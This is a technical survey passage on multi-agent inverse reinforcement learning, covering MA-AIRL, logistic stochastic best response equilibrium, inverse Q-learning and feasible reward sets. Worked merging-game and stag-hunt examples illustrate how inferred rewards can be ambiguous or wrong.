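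Dong and colleagues had two real robot arms carry a basket past an obstacle, and saw the arms start in opposite directions, then settle on the same side after replanning. The arms succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts after only 16 demonstrations. The approach depends on the agents having time to change course, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that in highly symmetric situations the agents may still pick incompatible options and collide, or get stuck trying to avoid each other.

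## How does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward for each agent?

When MA-GAIL succeeds, its discriminators output one half everywhere, so they provide no usable reward. Yu and colleagues designed multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (MA-AIRL) to keep the adversarial training but also recover a reward function for every agent. They changed the form of the discriminator and replaced the assumption that demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium, which can't account for demonstrators' mistakes.

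Suppose that in 100 recorded merges the merging driver always goes ahead, while the follower gives way 97 times and causes a crash three times. In an exact equilibrium, an agent takes two different actions only if both are equally good for it, so the follower would have to be indifferent between giving way and crashing. Under any reward that favours giving way, even slightly, the three crashes have probability zero, and so does the whole set of recordings. Correlated equilibrium has the same problem.

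Quantal response, in which better actions are only more likely, turns the mistakes into information. With $\lambda=1$, a follower who gives way 97 times in 100 must value giving way about $\log(97/3)\approx 3.5$ more than holding speed. If all the agents respond to one another in this way, the result is a logistic quantal response equilibrium:

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big]\Big)\quad\text{for every agent } i,$$

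where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the return that agent $i$ can expect after the joint action $a$ in state $s$.

Yu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. This loses no generality, because doubling $\lambda$ and halving every reward leaves behaviour unchanged. But it means we can't compare the sizes of two agents' inferred rewards, since an agent with larger inferred rewards may care more or may just make fewer mistakes. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates rewards and rationality together for competitive games, and its matrix-game experiments normally fix the length of the reward's parameter vector at 1. In recent theoretical work, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses quantal response to recover rewards in two-player zero-sum games under linear assumptions.

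Quantal response equilibrium posed a problem for Yu and colleagues because it is a set of equations to solve, not a formula for behaviour, and the equations can have several solutions. The merging table with $\lambda=1$ has three. In one, the merging driver merges 88% of the time and the follower almost always gives way. In another, the merging driver almost never merges and the follower holds speed 88% of the time. The third lies between these, with the merging driver merging 24% of the time and the follower giving way 76% of the time. A learner that scores candidate rewards by how probable they make the recordings needs a single probability for each joint action.

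### Letting the agents revise in turn

Yu and colleagues get a single distribution by imagining that the agents revise their actions one after another. In a game with a single decision, agent $i$ looks at what the others have currently chosen and draws a new action with probability

$$P_i(a_i\mid a_{-i})=\frac{\exp\big(\lambda\,r_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\lambda\,r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big)}.$$

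Then the next agent does the same, and so on, round after round. The frequencies of the joint actions eventually settle into the same distribution, whatever the agents started with. This distribution is the *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium* (LSBRE). The rounds only define the distribution, and no time passes in the game while they run.

Here is the result for the merging table with $\lambda=1$:

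| | Follower gives way | Follower holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Merging driver merges | 46.8% | 0.0008% |
| Merging driver waits | 6.3% | 46.8% |

The drivers' actions are strongly correlated because each driver revises after seeing what the other has chosen. There is now one equilibrium instead of three, but it mixes the two conventions equally. A town where one driver always merges and the other always gives way isn't playing the equilibrium that the table's rewards produce. To reproduce recordings from that town, the inferred rewards would also have to make the opposite convention unattractive. Yu and colleagues' definition therefore removes the equilibrium-selection problem by ruling out groups that have settled on one of several equally good conventions.

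For games with many steps, they work backwards. At the last step, $Q_i$ is the reward, and the agents revise in turn as above. At each earlier step, $Q_i$ is the immediate reward, plus the reward the agent can expect under the equilibria already computed for later steps, plus a bonus for the entropy of its own later choices. Each state at each step has its own revision process.

### Fitting one agent at a time

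A learner could choose the reward parameters $\omega$ that maximise the probability of the recorded joint actions, but this probability is hard to compute because the distribution that the revisions settle into generally has no closed form. The learner would have to work out the distribution again for every candidate $\omega$, and ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state.

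The rule that each agent uses when it revises is much easier to compute, because its denominator covers only that agent's own actions. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the joint probability with a product of these rules, known as a pseudolikelihood:

$$\pi(a\mid s;\omega)\;\longrightarrow\;\prod_{i=1}^N\pi_i(a_i\mid a_{-i},s;\omega_i).$$

For ten agents with five actions each, the pseudolikelihood takes 50 terms to compute. It differs from the joint probability. For "merge" and "give way", for example, the pseudolikelihood is 0.88 and the joint probability is 0.468. The hope is that both are largest at the same $\omega$. The gradient of the pseudolikelihood compares how often agent $i$ took each action in the recordings, given what the others did, with how often it would under its rule. The gradient is zero when the two match.

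Yu and colleagues' consistency theorem shows that, as the number of recordings grows, the equation "gradient equals zero" has a solution that approaches the maximiser of the true joint likelihood, with probability tending to one. The theorem assumes that the recordings are independent samples from an LSBRE for some set of rewards, and that each agent's rule is differentiable in its parameters. Yu and colleagues also assume that the equilibrium is unique. The theorem does not give the number of recordings needed, or guarantee that training will find the right solution if there are several.

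The proof also assumes that the conditional frequencies in the recordings equal the rules the agents used. This is true only if a single joint distribution can have all those rules as its conditionals. Agents with a shared reward meet this condition, as does the merging table, but competitive games may not.

Suppose two players each show a coin. The first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the second has the opposite rewards. With $\lambda=1$, a player who revises its choice gets the outcome it wants 88% of the time. If the second player always revises last, 88% of the recorded pairs differ. The first player's coin then matches the second's only 12% of the time, so fitting the first player's rule to these pairs gives it a reward for making the coins differ. The fitted rewards reproduce the recorded pairs perfectly, but the first player's reward has the wrong sign.

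Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may be incompatible, but cite earlier findings that rules *learned* from a large dataset are nearly compatible. In the coin game, the learned rules are compatible, but they are not the rules the players used.

With many time steps, even an agent's own rule is hard to compute, because $Q_i$ depends on everything that follows. Yu and colleagues avoid this computation by showing that the rule also solves a single-agent problem. If the others keep to their policies, agent $i$'s behaviour is the closest it can get to the path distribution in Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model. The learner therefore needs that model's normalising constant $Z$, a sum over all possible paths. It estimates $Z$ from paths sampled from a policy $q_i$, which it trains at the same time to favour high-reward paths so that the samples are useful. The reward and the policy improve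 against each other, which suits adversarial training.

### A discriminator with a reward inside

MA-AIRL gives each agent the discriminator

$$D_i(s,a)=\frac{\exp f_i(s,a)}{\exp f_i(s,a)+q_i(a_i\mid s)},$$

where $f_i$ is a neural network and $q_i(a_i\mid s)$ is the probability that the learner's current policy gives to the action. The form comes from the single-agent method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because the formula takes the learner's behaviour directly from its policy, the network has to represent only the demonstrators' behaviour.

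The policy's training signal is $\log D_i-\log(1-D_i)$, which simplifies to

$$f_i(s,a)-\log q_i(a_i\mid s).$$

The sum of this quantity over a run is the total of $f_i$ plus a bonus for randomness, so $f_i$ serves as the reward in maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

In a simple example, one agent has a single state and two actions, A and B. The demonstrator picks A with probability 0.8, and the learner starts by picking each action with probability 0.5. As in MA-GAIL, the best discriminator outputs $0.8/(0.8+0.5)\approx 0.615$ for action A. In the formula above, this requires $\exp f=0.8$.

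| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $f$ | $\log 0.8\approx -0.22$ | $\log 0.2\approx -1.61$ |
| $D$ when the learner picks each half the time | 0.615 | 0.286 |
| Training signal | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| $D$ when the learner matches the demonstrator | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training signal | 0 | 0 |

At first the signal is positive for A and negative for B, so the learner picks A more often. If it overshoots and picks A 90% of the time, the signal falls to −0.12 for A and rises to 0.69 for B, so the learner picks A less often. At 80% both signals are zero and the policy stops changing. The discriminator's output is then as uninformative as MA-GAIL's, but $f$ is still higher for A than for B by $\log 4\approx 1.39$.

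In a game with many states, $\exp f$ also contains the ratio of how often the demonstrators visit the state to how often the learners do. So $\exp f$ equals the demonstrator's probability only once the learners visit the state as often as the demonstrators did.

At the end of training, $f$ is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. Under the maximum entropy model, that is also the *advantage* of the action, which measures how good the action is in the long run compared with how good the state is. An agent that maximises $f$ will act like the demonstrator, but the advantage depends on the action's long-run effects in the training environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the reason for not using $f$ as the final reward. In its maze experiment, a point learned to reach a goal by going round one side of a wall, and then the researchers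 moved the wall. When trained on rewards that depended on actions, the point went back to its old route, which was now blocked. With several agents, how good an action is also depends on the other agents' policies, so a change of partner could presumably have the same effect as moving the wall.

### Separating the reward from its shaping

*Reward shaping* explains how two different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

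$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

If $\Phi$ is higher closer to the end of the ramp, a driver now earns something for each metre of progress and loses it again by falling back. Over a long run the extra terms cancel, except for the starting term $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no policy can affect. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Yu and colleagues cite a proof that shaping also leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged, and they extend the argument to their own equilibrium. Observing behaviour in one environment therefore isn't enough to distinguish a reward from its shaped versions.

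The advantage is itself a shaped reward, whose potential is the value of the state. MA-AIRL accordingly splits $f$ into two networks:

$$f_i(s,a,s')=g_i(s,a)+\gamma\,h_i(s')-h_i(s).$$

The network $h_i$ is meant to absorb the shaping, and the method returns $g_i$ as the agent's reward. For a single agent, this has been proven to work under strict conditions. The environment must be deterministic and sufficiently connected, and both the true reward and $g$ must depend only on the state. Then $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ equals the value function, each up to a constant.

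MA-AIRL's $g_i$ depends on actions as well as states, so this guarantee does not apply. Training does not prevent $g_i$ from containing its own shaping, and Yu and colleagues say only that the split mitigates the problem.

Removing actions from $g_i$, the obvious remedy, can fail when each agent has its own discriminator. Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, give the example of a speaker who sees the colour of a target and has to describe it to a listener. The speaker keeps seeing the same colour, and its message appears only in the listener's next observation. A discriminator that receives only the speaker's observations therefore doesn't receive the message, so the speaker can't learn what to say. A discriminator shared by both agents can detect a wrong message, but shared discriminators learned much more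 slowly in the paper's tests with 8 to 16 agents.

### What the algorithm does in practice

MA-AIRL starts from cloned policies and runs the same training loop as MA-GAIL, except that each discriminator update adjusts $g_i$ and $h_i$, and the reward for the policies is either $g_i$ alone or the full signal $f_i-\log q_i$.

The algorithm differs from the derivation in two ways. First, the discriminators receive the joint action in the derivation, but in the algorithm they receive only agent $i$'s own action, along with the state before and after it. The inferred reward can therefore reflect a partner's action only through its effect on the state. Like the decentralised variant of MA-GAIL, the algorithm can't represent the rewards in the merging table.

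Second, LSBRE can be a correlated distribution, but each agent samples its action independently from its policy $q_i(a_i\mid s)$. In the merging game, two drivers who kept their individual action frequencies from the equilibrium but chose independently would crash in 22% of meetings, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 under the equilibrium. In practice, MA-AIRL is therefore close to training several copies of the single-agent method side by side, and the solution concept affects the algorithm less than its place in the derivation suggests.

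Jeon and colleagues offer two reasons why separate discriminators still work well. The critics (value networks) receive every agent's observations and actions, and the training samples come from moments when the demonstrators were acting together. But, as in the left-right game, a discriminator that receives only one agent's data can't use the pairing of the agents' actions unless that agent observes what the others have done.

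### More agents and fewer demonstrations

Jeon and colleagues wanted the method to work with more agents. In MA-AIRL each agent has its own critic, and each critic's input grows with the number of agents. They replaced these with the attention critic that Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had developed for ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning. For agent $i$, it summarises everyone else in one weighted sum:

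$$\sum_{j\ne i}P_{i\to j}\,v_j,\qquad P_{i\to j}\propto\exp\big((W_K e_j)^\top W_Q e_i\big).$$

$e_j$ is a numerical description of agent $j$'s observation and action, and $v_j$ is the information agent $j$ passes on. The weight $P_{i\to j}$ is large when agent $j$ matters to agent $i$ at that moment. All agents share the matrices $W_K$ and $W_Q$, so the number of parameters grows only linearly with the number of agents. In one task, up to eight rovers follow directions from stationary towers that have access to the destinations. A rover's critic can learn to give most of the weight to its own tower.

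Jeon and colleagues also store old practice runs and reuse them, which saves simulator time. In principle, the discriminators should be trained only on the current policies' behavior, but they don't correct for the older data and report no harm. Neither change affects how the method infers rewards.

Demonstrations can be scarcer than simulator time, especially with real robots. In *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) create extra demonstrations by rotating and reflecting the ones they have. If a group of robots gathers in the middle of a room, the same recording rotated by 90 degrees is also a valid demonstration, provided that the directions of movement rotate too. Distances and the robots' internal states don't change. Four rotations and four reflections give eight versions of each recording. They also transform the learners' own runs,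 and the discriminator's loss includes both the original and the transformed samples. The technique works with MA-GAIL as well as MA-AIRL.

Tian and colleagues prove that the extra data never raise the worst-case bound on the reward error. The proof assumes the demonstrators are a team acting optimally for a single reward, so it doesn't cover agents with conflicting aims. It also requires both the environment and the demonstrators' policies to have the symmetry. For example, reflecting a recording of traffic that keeps to the right produces traffic that keeps to the left, which would teach the learner the wrong convention.

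### One function in place of two

Adversarial training can be unstable because the reward and the policy keep changing in response to each other. For a single agent, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, found a way to learn both at once. They use the soft Q-function, which is the expected return of an action when the agent also gets credit for randomness later on. Once $Q$ is known, everything else follows:

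$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi_Q(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

In the two-action example, setting $Q$ to $\log 0.8$ for one action and $\log 0.2$ for the other gives $V=0$ and the demonstrator's policy. Because a formula gives the best policy for every $Q$, inverse reinforcement learning no longer requires a search over policies. As long as the actions are discrete, the problem becomes a concave maximisation over $Q$ alone.

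When the learner has only the recordings and no simulator, one version of the objective (rearranged slightly) is

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_{\pi_E}}\Big[\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)-\frac{1}{4\alpha}\,r_Q(s,a)^2\Big],$$

with the occupancy measure scaled to sum to one. The first term is exactly the objective of behaviour cloning. The second penalises policies that only large rewards could explain, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. As $\alpha$ grows the penalty vanishes and the method becomes cloning, so here the difference between copying behaviour and inferring a reward comes down to one penalty term.

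With several agents, a $Q$ over joint actions grows too large, and an agent can't pick its own action from it without knowing what the others will do. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, have each agent learn an average over the others' actions instead:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\big],\qquad \pi_i(a_i\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\lambda\,\bar Q_i(s,a_i)\big).$$

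The condition credited to Yu and colleagues is actually the one for quantal response equilibrium. In logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE), an agent responds to the others' actual choices, not to an average over their possible choices. If the other policies stay fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem and Garg and colleagues' objective applies. But the policies all change during training, so the guarantee of a single concave problem doesn't extend to the group.

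Averaging also hides how the reward depends on the other agents' actions. If the follower gives way 90% of the time, the average reward for merging in the table is $0.9\times 2-0.1\times 10=0.8$. A reward of 0.8 for merging, whatever the follower does, would have the same average. Haynam and colleagues afterwards fit a reward over joint actions whose averages must match the averaged reward, so their regulariser determines how the fitted reward depends on the other agents.

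For teams that share a reward, *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023) gives each agent a local $Q_i$ based on its own observations. The method computes each agent's local value and local reward from $Q_i$, and two *mixing networks* combine these into values and rewards for the whole team. Another network sets the mixing weights from the global state, so an agent's reward can count for more in some situations than in others. If the weights are non-negative and the activation functions are convex and non-decreasing, the training loss is convex in the local $Q$-functions. After training, each agent can act on its own $Q_i$ without the mixing networks. If the mixing is just a weighted sum, the method is equivalent to training each agent separately.

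This simplification doesn't extend to continuous actions, such as steering angles. The sum in $V$ can't be computed exactly for them, so Bui and colleagues bring back a separate policy and with it the two-sided optimisation. Garg and colleagues warn that the rewards from their method depend on the environment's dynamics, so they are hard to reuse in a new environment.

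## Can the agents' true rewards be worked out from what they did?

MA-AIRL and inverse Q-learning return one reward function for each agent, although many others would explain the same recordings. A separate line of work, which grew out of game theory, starts with the usually large set of rewards that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium.

The stag hunt, a textbook game, shows why. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing the other's choice. If both choose stag, they catch it and each gets 4. A hunter who chooses stag alone gets nothing, and one who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

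| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag together is a Nash equilibrium, since a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. Hunting hare together is another. In a third, each hunter hunts stag with probability 3/4, which makes stag and hare equally good for the other.

Now suppose that somebody who doesn't know the payoffs watches the hunters, and they go for stag together every time. If this is an equilibrium, then

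$$r_1(\text{stag},\text{stag})\ge r_1(\text{hare},\text{stag}),\qquad r_2(\text{stag},\text{stag})\ge r_2(\text{stag},\text{hare}),$$

where the first hunter's action comes first. Nothing else follows. Four of the game's eight payoffs appear in neither inequality, and they are the payoffs for a hunter whose partner goes for hare. The observer therefore can't learn that hunting stag is risky. Payoffs of zero everywhere fit the observation, and so do payoffs under which hunting stag alone is the best outcome of all for a hunter whose partner prefers hare.

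### Methods that pick one answer

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) describes *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan et al., 2010) as the first extension of IRL to multiple agents. The 2010 method infers rewards for agents under a central controller. Because the controller decides for every agent, the method does not need to account for whether any of them would prefer to act differently.

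*Computational Rationalization: The Inverse Equilibrium Problem* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) infers players' utilities from their strategic behaviour, taking the form of the game as known (An and Du, *DIML*, 2026). The method assumes a correlated equilibrium and combines conditions on the players' regret with the principle of maximum entropy. Lin, Beling and Cogill point out in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014) that it covers only games with a single simultaneous decision.

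Lin and colleagues had developed a method for Markov games in which two players have exactly opposite rewards. It assumes that the observer knows both players' policies in full, along with the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and that the policies form an equilibrium. The observer also supplies a guess about the rewards, in the form of a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The method then solves

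$$\min_r\;\tfrac12(r-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)\quad\text{subject to: neither player gains by switching to another action,}$$

where $r$ lists player 1's reward for every state and pair of actions, and player 2's reward is $-r$. With the policies fixed, the gain from switching is linear in the rewards, so this is an ordinary convex problem. It returns a single reward function, the most probable one under the guess that makes the observed policies an equilibrium. Where the equilibrium conditions leave a reward open, the answer comes from the guess.

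Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, do not need opposite rewards. They assume that the observer has a formula for each player's payoff $u_i$ with unknown parameters $\theta$, and a simulator or other means of evaluating it. If $x$ is the observed joint strategy, they solve

$$\min_\theta\max_y\;\sum_i\Big(u_i(y_i,x_{-i};\theta)-u_i(x;\theta)\Big).$$

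The sum, which Song and colleagues derived for MA-GAIL, adds up what each agent would gain by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. One can picture a contest between a stabiliser, who picks parameters $\theta$ that make the observed strategies look rational, and a destabiliser, who picks the changes that would have gained the agents the most. If the stabiliser reduces the sum to zero, the observed strategies are a Nash equilibrium under $\theta$.

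Finding an equilibrium from known rewards is hard in general, but the inverse problem can be much easier. Once the agents' strategies $x$ are fixed, each possible deviation puts only one condition on the payoffs. If the gains from deviating are convex in the reward parameters $\theta$, standard gradient methods find one set of parameters in polynomial time. When the observer has only recordings of play, not the strategies themselves, the method searches for parameters together with an equilibrium that reproduces the recordings on average.

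Goktas and colleagues rely on the payoff formula to exclude trivial answers, such as payoffs of zero everywhere, so their result can be only as good as the formula. In Spanish electricity markets, their method predicted prices better than ARIMA, a common statistical forecasting model. This does not show that the inferred payoffs are the traders' real ones, since different payoffs might give equally good forecasts.

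### Does it help to model the opponent?

An observer could treat the other players as part of the environment and use a single-agent method. Lin and colleagues tested this in simplified football on a grid of four rows and five columns. Players A and B move at the same time, one square at a time, and each tries to carry the ball into either of two goal squares. If they land on the same square, the ball changes hands with a known probability $\beta$, normally 0.6. In a second version, the player with the ball can also shoot, with a chance of scoring that depends on where the player stands.

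The single-agent method infers A's reward for each state and each of A's own actions, averaged over what B does:

$$\bar r_1(s,a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,r_1(s,a_1,a_2).$$

The multi-agent method infers $r_1(s,a_1,a_2)$ itself. Lin and colleagues gave both methods the players' true equilibrium policies and guesses of the same quality. In their plots, the rewards inferred by the multi-agent method are visibly closer to the true ones.

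They then let the two sets of rewards compete in the version with shooting. Player A planned from the single-agent rewards and player B from the multi-agent rewards, for 5,000 rounds in each setting. B won the following shares of the games that had a winner:

| Initial guess about where points come from | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=0.6$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the ball is good | 100% | 100% | 100% |
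| The goal is somewhere along the end line | 77.1% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| The goal is in the correct two squares | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The players are otherwise about evenly matched, so these differences are large. The middle row is puzzling because Player A did best with a mediocre guess and lost every decided game with the most accurate one. Lin and colleagues do not explain why.

The experiment also does not test a learner that copies. Both methods started from the players' complete policies, so a learner could have played A's recorded policy. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, on average, against any opponent, so at $\beta=0.6$ the copy should have earned about that much against B. The results support modelling the opponent when inferring rewards, but they give no reason to infer rewards instead of copying unless the game will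 change.

### The set of all rewards that fit

Freihaut and Ramponi describe the whole *feasible reward set* instead of picking one reward. This set contains every combination of reward functions, one for each agent, under which the observed joint policy is a Nash equilibrium from every state.

The set has an explicit formula if the observed equilibrium is pure, which means that each agent always takes one particular action $a_i^*$ in each state. While the other agents keep to their equilibrium actions $a_{-i}^*$, agent $i$'s reward must have the form

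$$r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}^*)=V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}^*)\,V_i(s')-A_i(s,a_i).$$

$V_i$ can be any function of the state, and it equals the agent's expected return from that state on. $A_i$ is the expected return the agent loses by taking a given action for one step instead of the equilibrium action. It is zero for the equilibrium action and zero or more for every other action. The two terms with $V_i$ are reward shaping of the kind that MA-AIRL is designed to separate out, with $-V_i$ as the potential. So a feasible reward consists of penalties for actions the agent did not take, plus arbitrary shaping.

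When another agent departs from $a_{-i}^*$, agent $i$'s reward can be anything. The lemma as printed fixes these rewards too, but the definition of an equilibrium does not require that, and Freihaut and Ramponi's own stag-hunt example leaves them free. With a single agent, no other agent can depart, so the formula covers every action. With ten agents who have five actions each, it covers 5 of the 9,765,625 joint actions in each state.

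### Why several agents make ambiguity worse

A single agent's optimal policies all earn the same return under a given reward, so a planner can use any of them. In a game, different equilibria can have different values. A planner that has the hunters' true payoffs may therefore still compute the equilibrium in which both hunt hare, which earns them 3 each instead of the 4 each they would get by hunting stag together.

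Inferred payoffs can also create equilibria that the real game does not have. Freihaut and Ramponi give these payoffs as one possible inference from two hunters who always go for stag:

| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 hunts stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Hunter 1 hunts hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

Hunting stag together is an equilibrium here, as it must be to fit the observed behavior. But hunter 1 hunting stag while hunter 2 hunts hare is now an equilibrium too. If two real hunters followed that plan, hunter 1 would catch nothing even though a hare was available.

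This example relies on a tie, because each hunter is indifferent between stag and hare when the partner hunts stag. Requiring every agent to strictly prefer its recorded action would rule out such ties. The recorded policy would then be the only optimal one for a single agent, but with two agents the requirement doesn't constrain the rewards when both deviate at once, so a planner may still find an equilibrium in which both do something useless.

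In a Markov game, the effects of such a mistake can be permanent. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which two players each earn 1 at every later step if their first moves match, and nothing at any later step if they don't. Rewards inferred from one matching equilibrium can make a mismatch look like an equilibrium too. A player who follows this false equilibrium loses a total discounted reward of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, or about 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. No mistake can cause a loss of a larger order, because rewards are bounded.

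Freihaut and Ramponi state this result for any algorithm that returns a feasible reward that isn't constant. However, their proof gives only one bad reward, so it shows that the feasible set contains harmful rewards but not that every algorithm will choose one. One way of choosing worked well in their small test, in which two agents crossed a three-by-three grid. They chose the feasible reward that made the demonstrators' actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin. When they added an obstacle to the grid, cloned behaviour left one agent unable to reach its goal, while policies planned from the inferred rewards did better, especially with more samples.

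They also bound the data needed to find the feasible set. Their observer can try out any joint action in any state in a simulator, and needs a number of samples of order at most

$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S|\prod_i|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ the number of states and $|A_i|$ the number of agent $i$'s actions. For every truly feasible reward, the recovered set then contains one whose equilibria leave no agent more than $\varepsilon$ to gain by departing, and the converse holds as well. Almost all the samples go into learning the transitions, because a pure policy shows itself the first time someone looks. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, and so does the bound. But the bound is for finding the *set*. The agents' true rewards are somewhere in it, and more samples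 of the same equilibrium will not reveal where.

### What mistakes reveal

As in MA-AIRL, an agent's mistakes carry information about how strongly it prefers one action to another. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore turn to quantal response equilibrium, which they obtain by *entropy regularisation*, a bonus that each agent receives for acting randomly. Every agent then takes every action some of the time, and the inequalities become equations:

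$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})=\frac1\lambda\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)+V_i(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_i(s')\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the agents' rationality and the expectation is over the next state when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$. In the two-player game that they used to demonstrate the problem, rewards inferred from such behaviour produced no new pure equilibria.

The left-hand side is again the reward averaged over the other agents' actions, as in the single-agent method for the football game. With two agents and five actions each, there are 25 rewards per state for each agent but only five equations. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) shows how to split the multi-agent problem into one single-agent problem per agent. The paper also reports that rewards learned naively this way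 tend to lack insightful structure.

These equations hold only if the agents play an exact quantal response equilibrium, and the observer has to know $\lambda$. Rare actions are a further difficulty, because estimating the logarithm of a small probability takes a lot of data. If no action has a probability below $\Delta_{\min}$, the sample bound for two players is the earlier one multiplied by $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$. For an action that an agent takes 5.9% of the time, that factor is about 80,000. (This is an upper bound, so the real requirement may be far lower.)

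Entropy regularisation guarantees a unique equilibrium only if the agents are random enough, though Freihaut and Ramponi give uniqueness as another reason for using it. The merging game has three quantal response equilibria at $\lambda=1$. The stag hunt has only one at $\lambda=1$, but three once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.6. At $\lambda=4$, the hunters go for stag 97%, 87% or less than 0.001% of the time, depending on the equilibrium. The equations still hold for whichever equilibrium the recordings come from, but a planner that starts from the inferred rewards still has to choose between equilibria.

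### The stag hunt with imperfect hunters

A short calculation shows how far wrong an inferred reward can go while explaining the data perfectly. (It is a worked example, not a published result.) Let both hunters have rationality $\lambda=1$. If each hunts stag with probability $p$, then stag is worth $4p$ on average and hare is worth 3, so in equilibrium

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{3-4p}}.$$

The only solution is $p\approx0.0594$, so each hunter independently goes for stag about 5.9% of the time and earns about 2.84 per hunt.

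In Yu and colleagues' model for MA-AIRL, an agent responds to what the others actually chose. When the model is fitted to the hunters' choices, the advantage of stag over hare is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the hunter chose stag to how often the hunter chose hare, calculated separately for each choice by the partner. Because the hunters choose independently, the advantage is $\log(0.0594/0.9406)\approx-2.76$ whether the partner chose stag or hare.

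| Advantage of stag over hare | True payoffs | Fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| When the partner hunts stag | +1 | −2.76 |
| When the partner hunts hare | −3 | −2.76 |

The fitted rewards reproduce the recorded behaviour exactly, but they make hare the best choice whatever the partner does, which is wrong when the partner cooperates. Two hunters who optimise these rewards will always hunt hare and earn 3 each, slightly more than before. A planner using the true payoffs might also have settled on hare, but it could have found the equilibrium that earns them 4 each.

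More recordings would not help, because the error arises from how the hunters' way of choosing differs from the model. If they had revised their choices in turn, as the model assumes, they would both hunt stag 11% of the time and both hunt hare 81% of the time. A hunter whose partner hunts stag would hunt stag 73% of the time, and the fit would recover both +1 and −3.

Fitting the correct model to the original hunters doesn't settle the matter either. Write $\Delta_S$ for the advantage of stag when the partner hunts stag and $\Delta_H$ for its advantage when the partner hunts hare. All that quantal response yields is the average,

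$$0.0594\,\Delta_S+0.9406\,\Delta_H\approx-2.76.$$

The true values of +1 and −3 satisfy this, and so does −2.76 for both. A learner that keeps rewards small by minimising the sum of their squares would return about −0.18 and −2.93, which still makes stag the wrong choice when the partner hunts stag. The partner hunts stag so rarely that $\Delta_S$ barely affects what the hunter does.

### More equilibria and more partners

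Observing the hunter with a different partner gives a second equation. Suppose the same hunter knows that the new partner goes for stag half the time. Stag is now worth 2 on average and hare still 3, so the hunter chooses stag about 27% of the time, and the observer can conclude that $\tfrac12\Delta_S+\tfrac12\Delta_H=-1$. The only solution to both equations is $\Delta_S=+1$ and $\Delta_H=-3$.

Observing several equilibria can do the same for hunters who never make mistakes. Watching them hunt stag together shows that $\Delta_S\ge0$, and watching them hunt hare together shows that $\Delta_H\le0$. In the equilibrium where each hunts stag with probability 3/4, the two choices must be equally good, so $\tfrac34\Delta_S+\tfrac14\Delta_H=0$ and $\Delta_H=-3\Delta_S$. Together, the three equilibria determine the advantages up to scale. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore propose a stricter feasible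 set, containing only rewards that support every equilibrium of the original game. Using this set requires knowing all those equilibria, but a group that has settled on one will not demonstrate the others, and computing even one is intractable in general.

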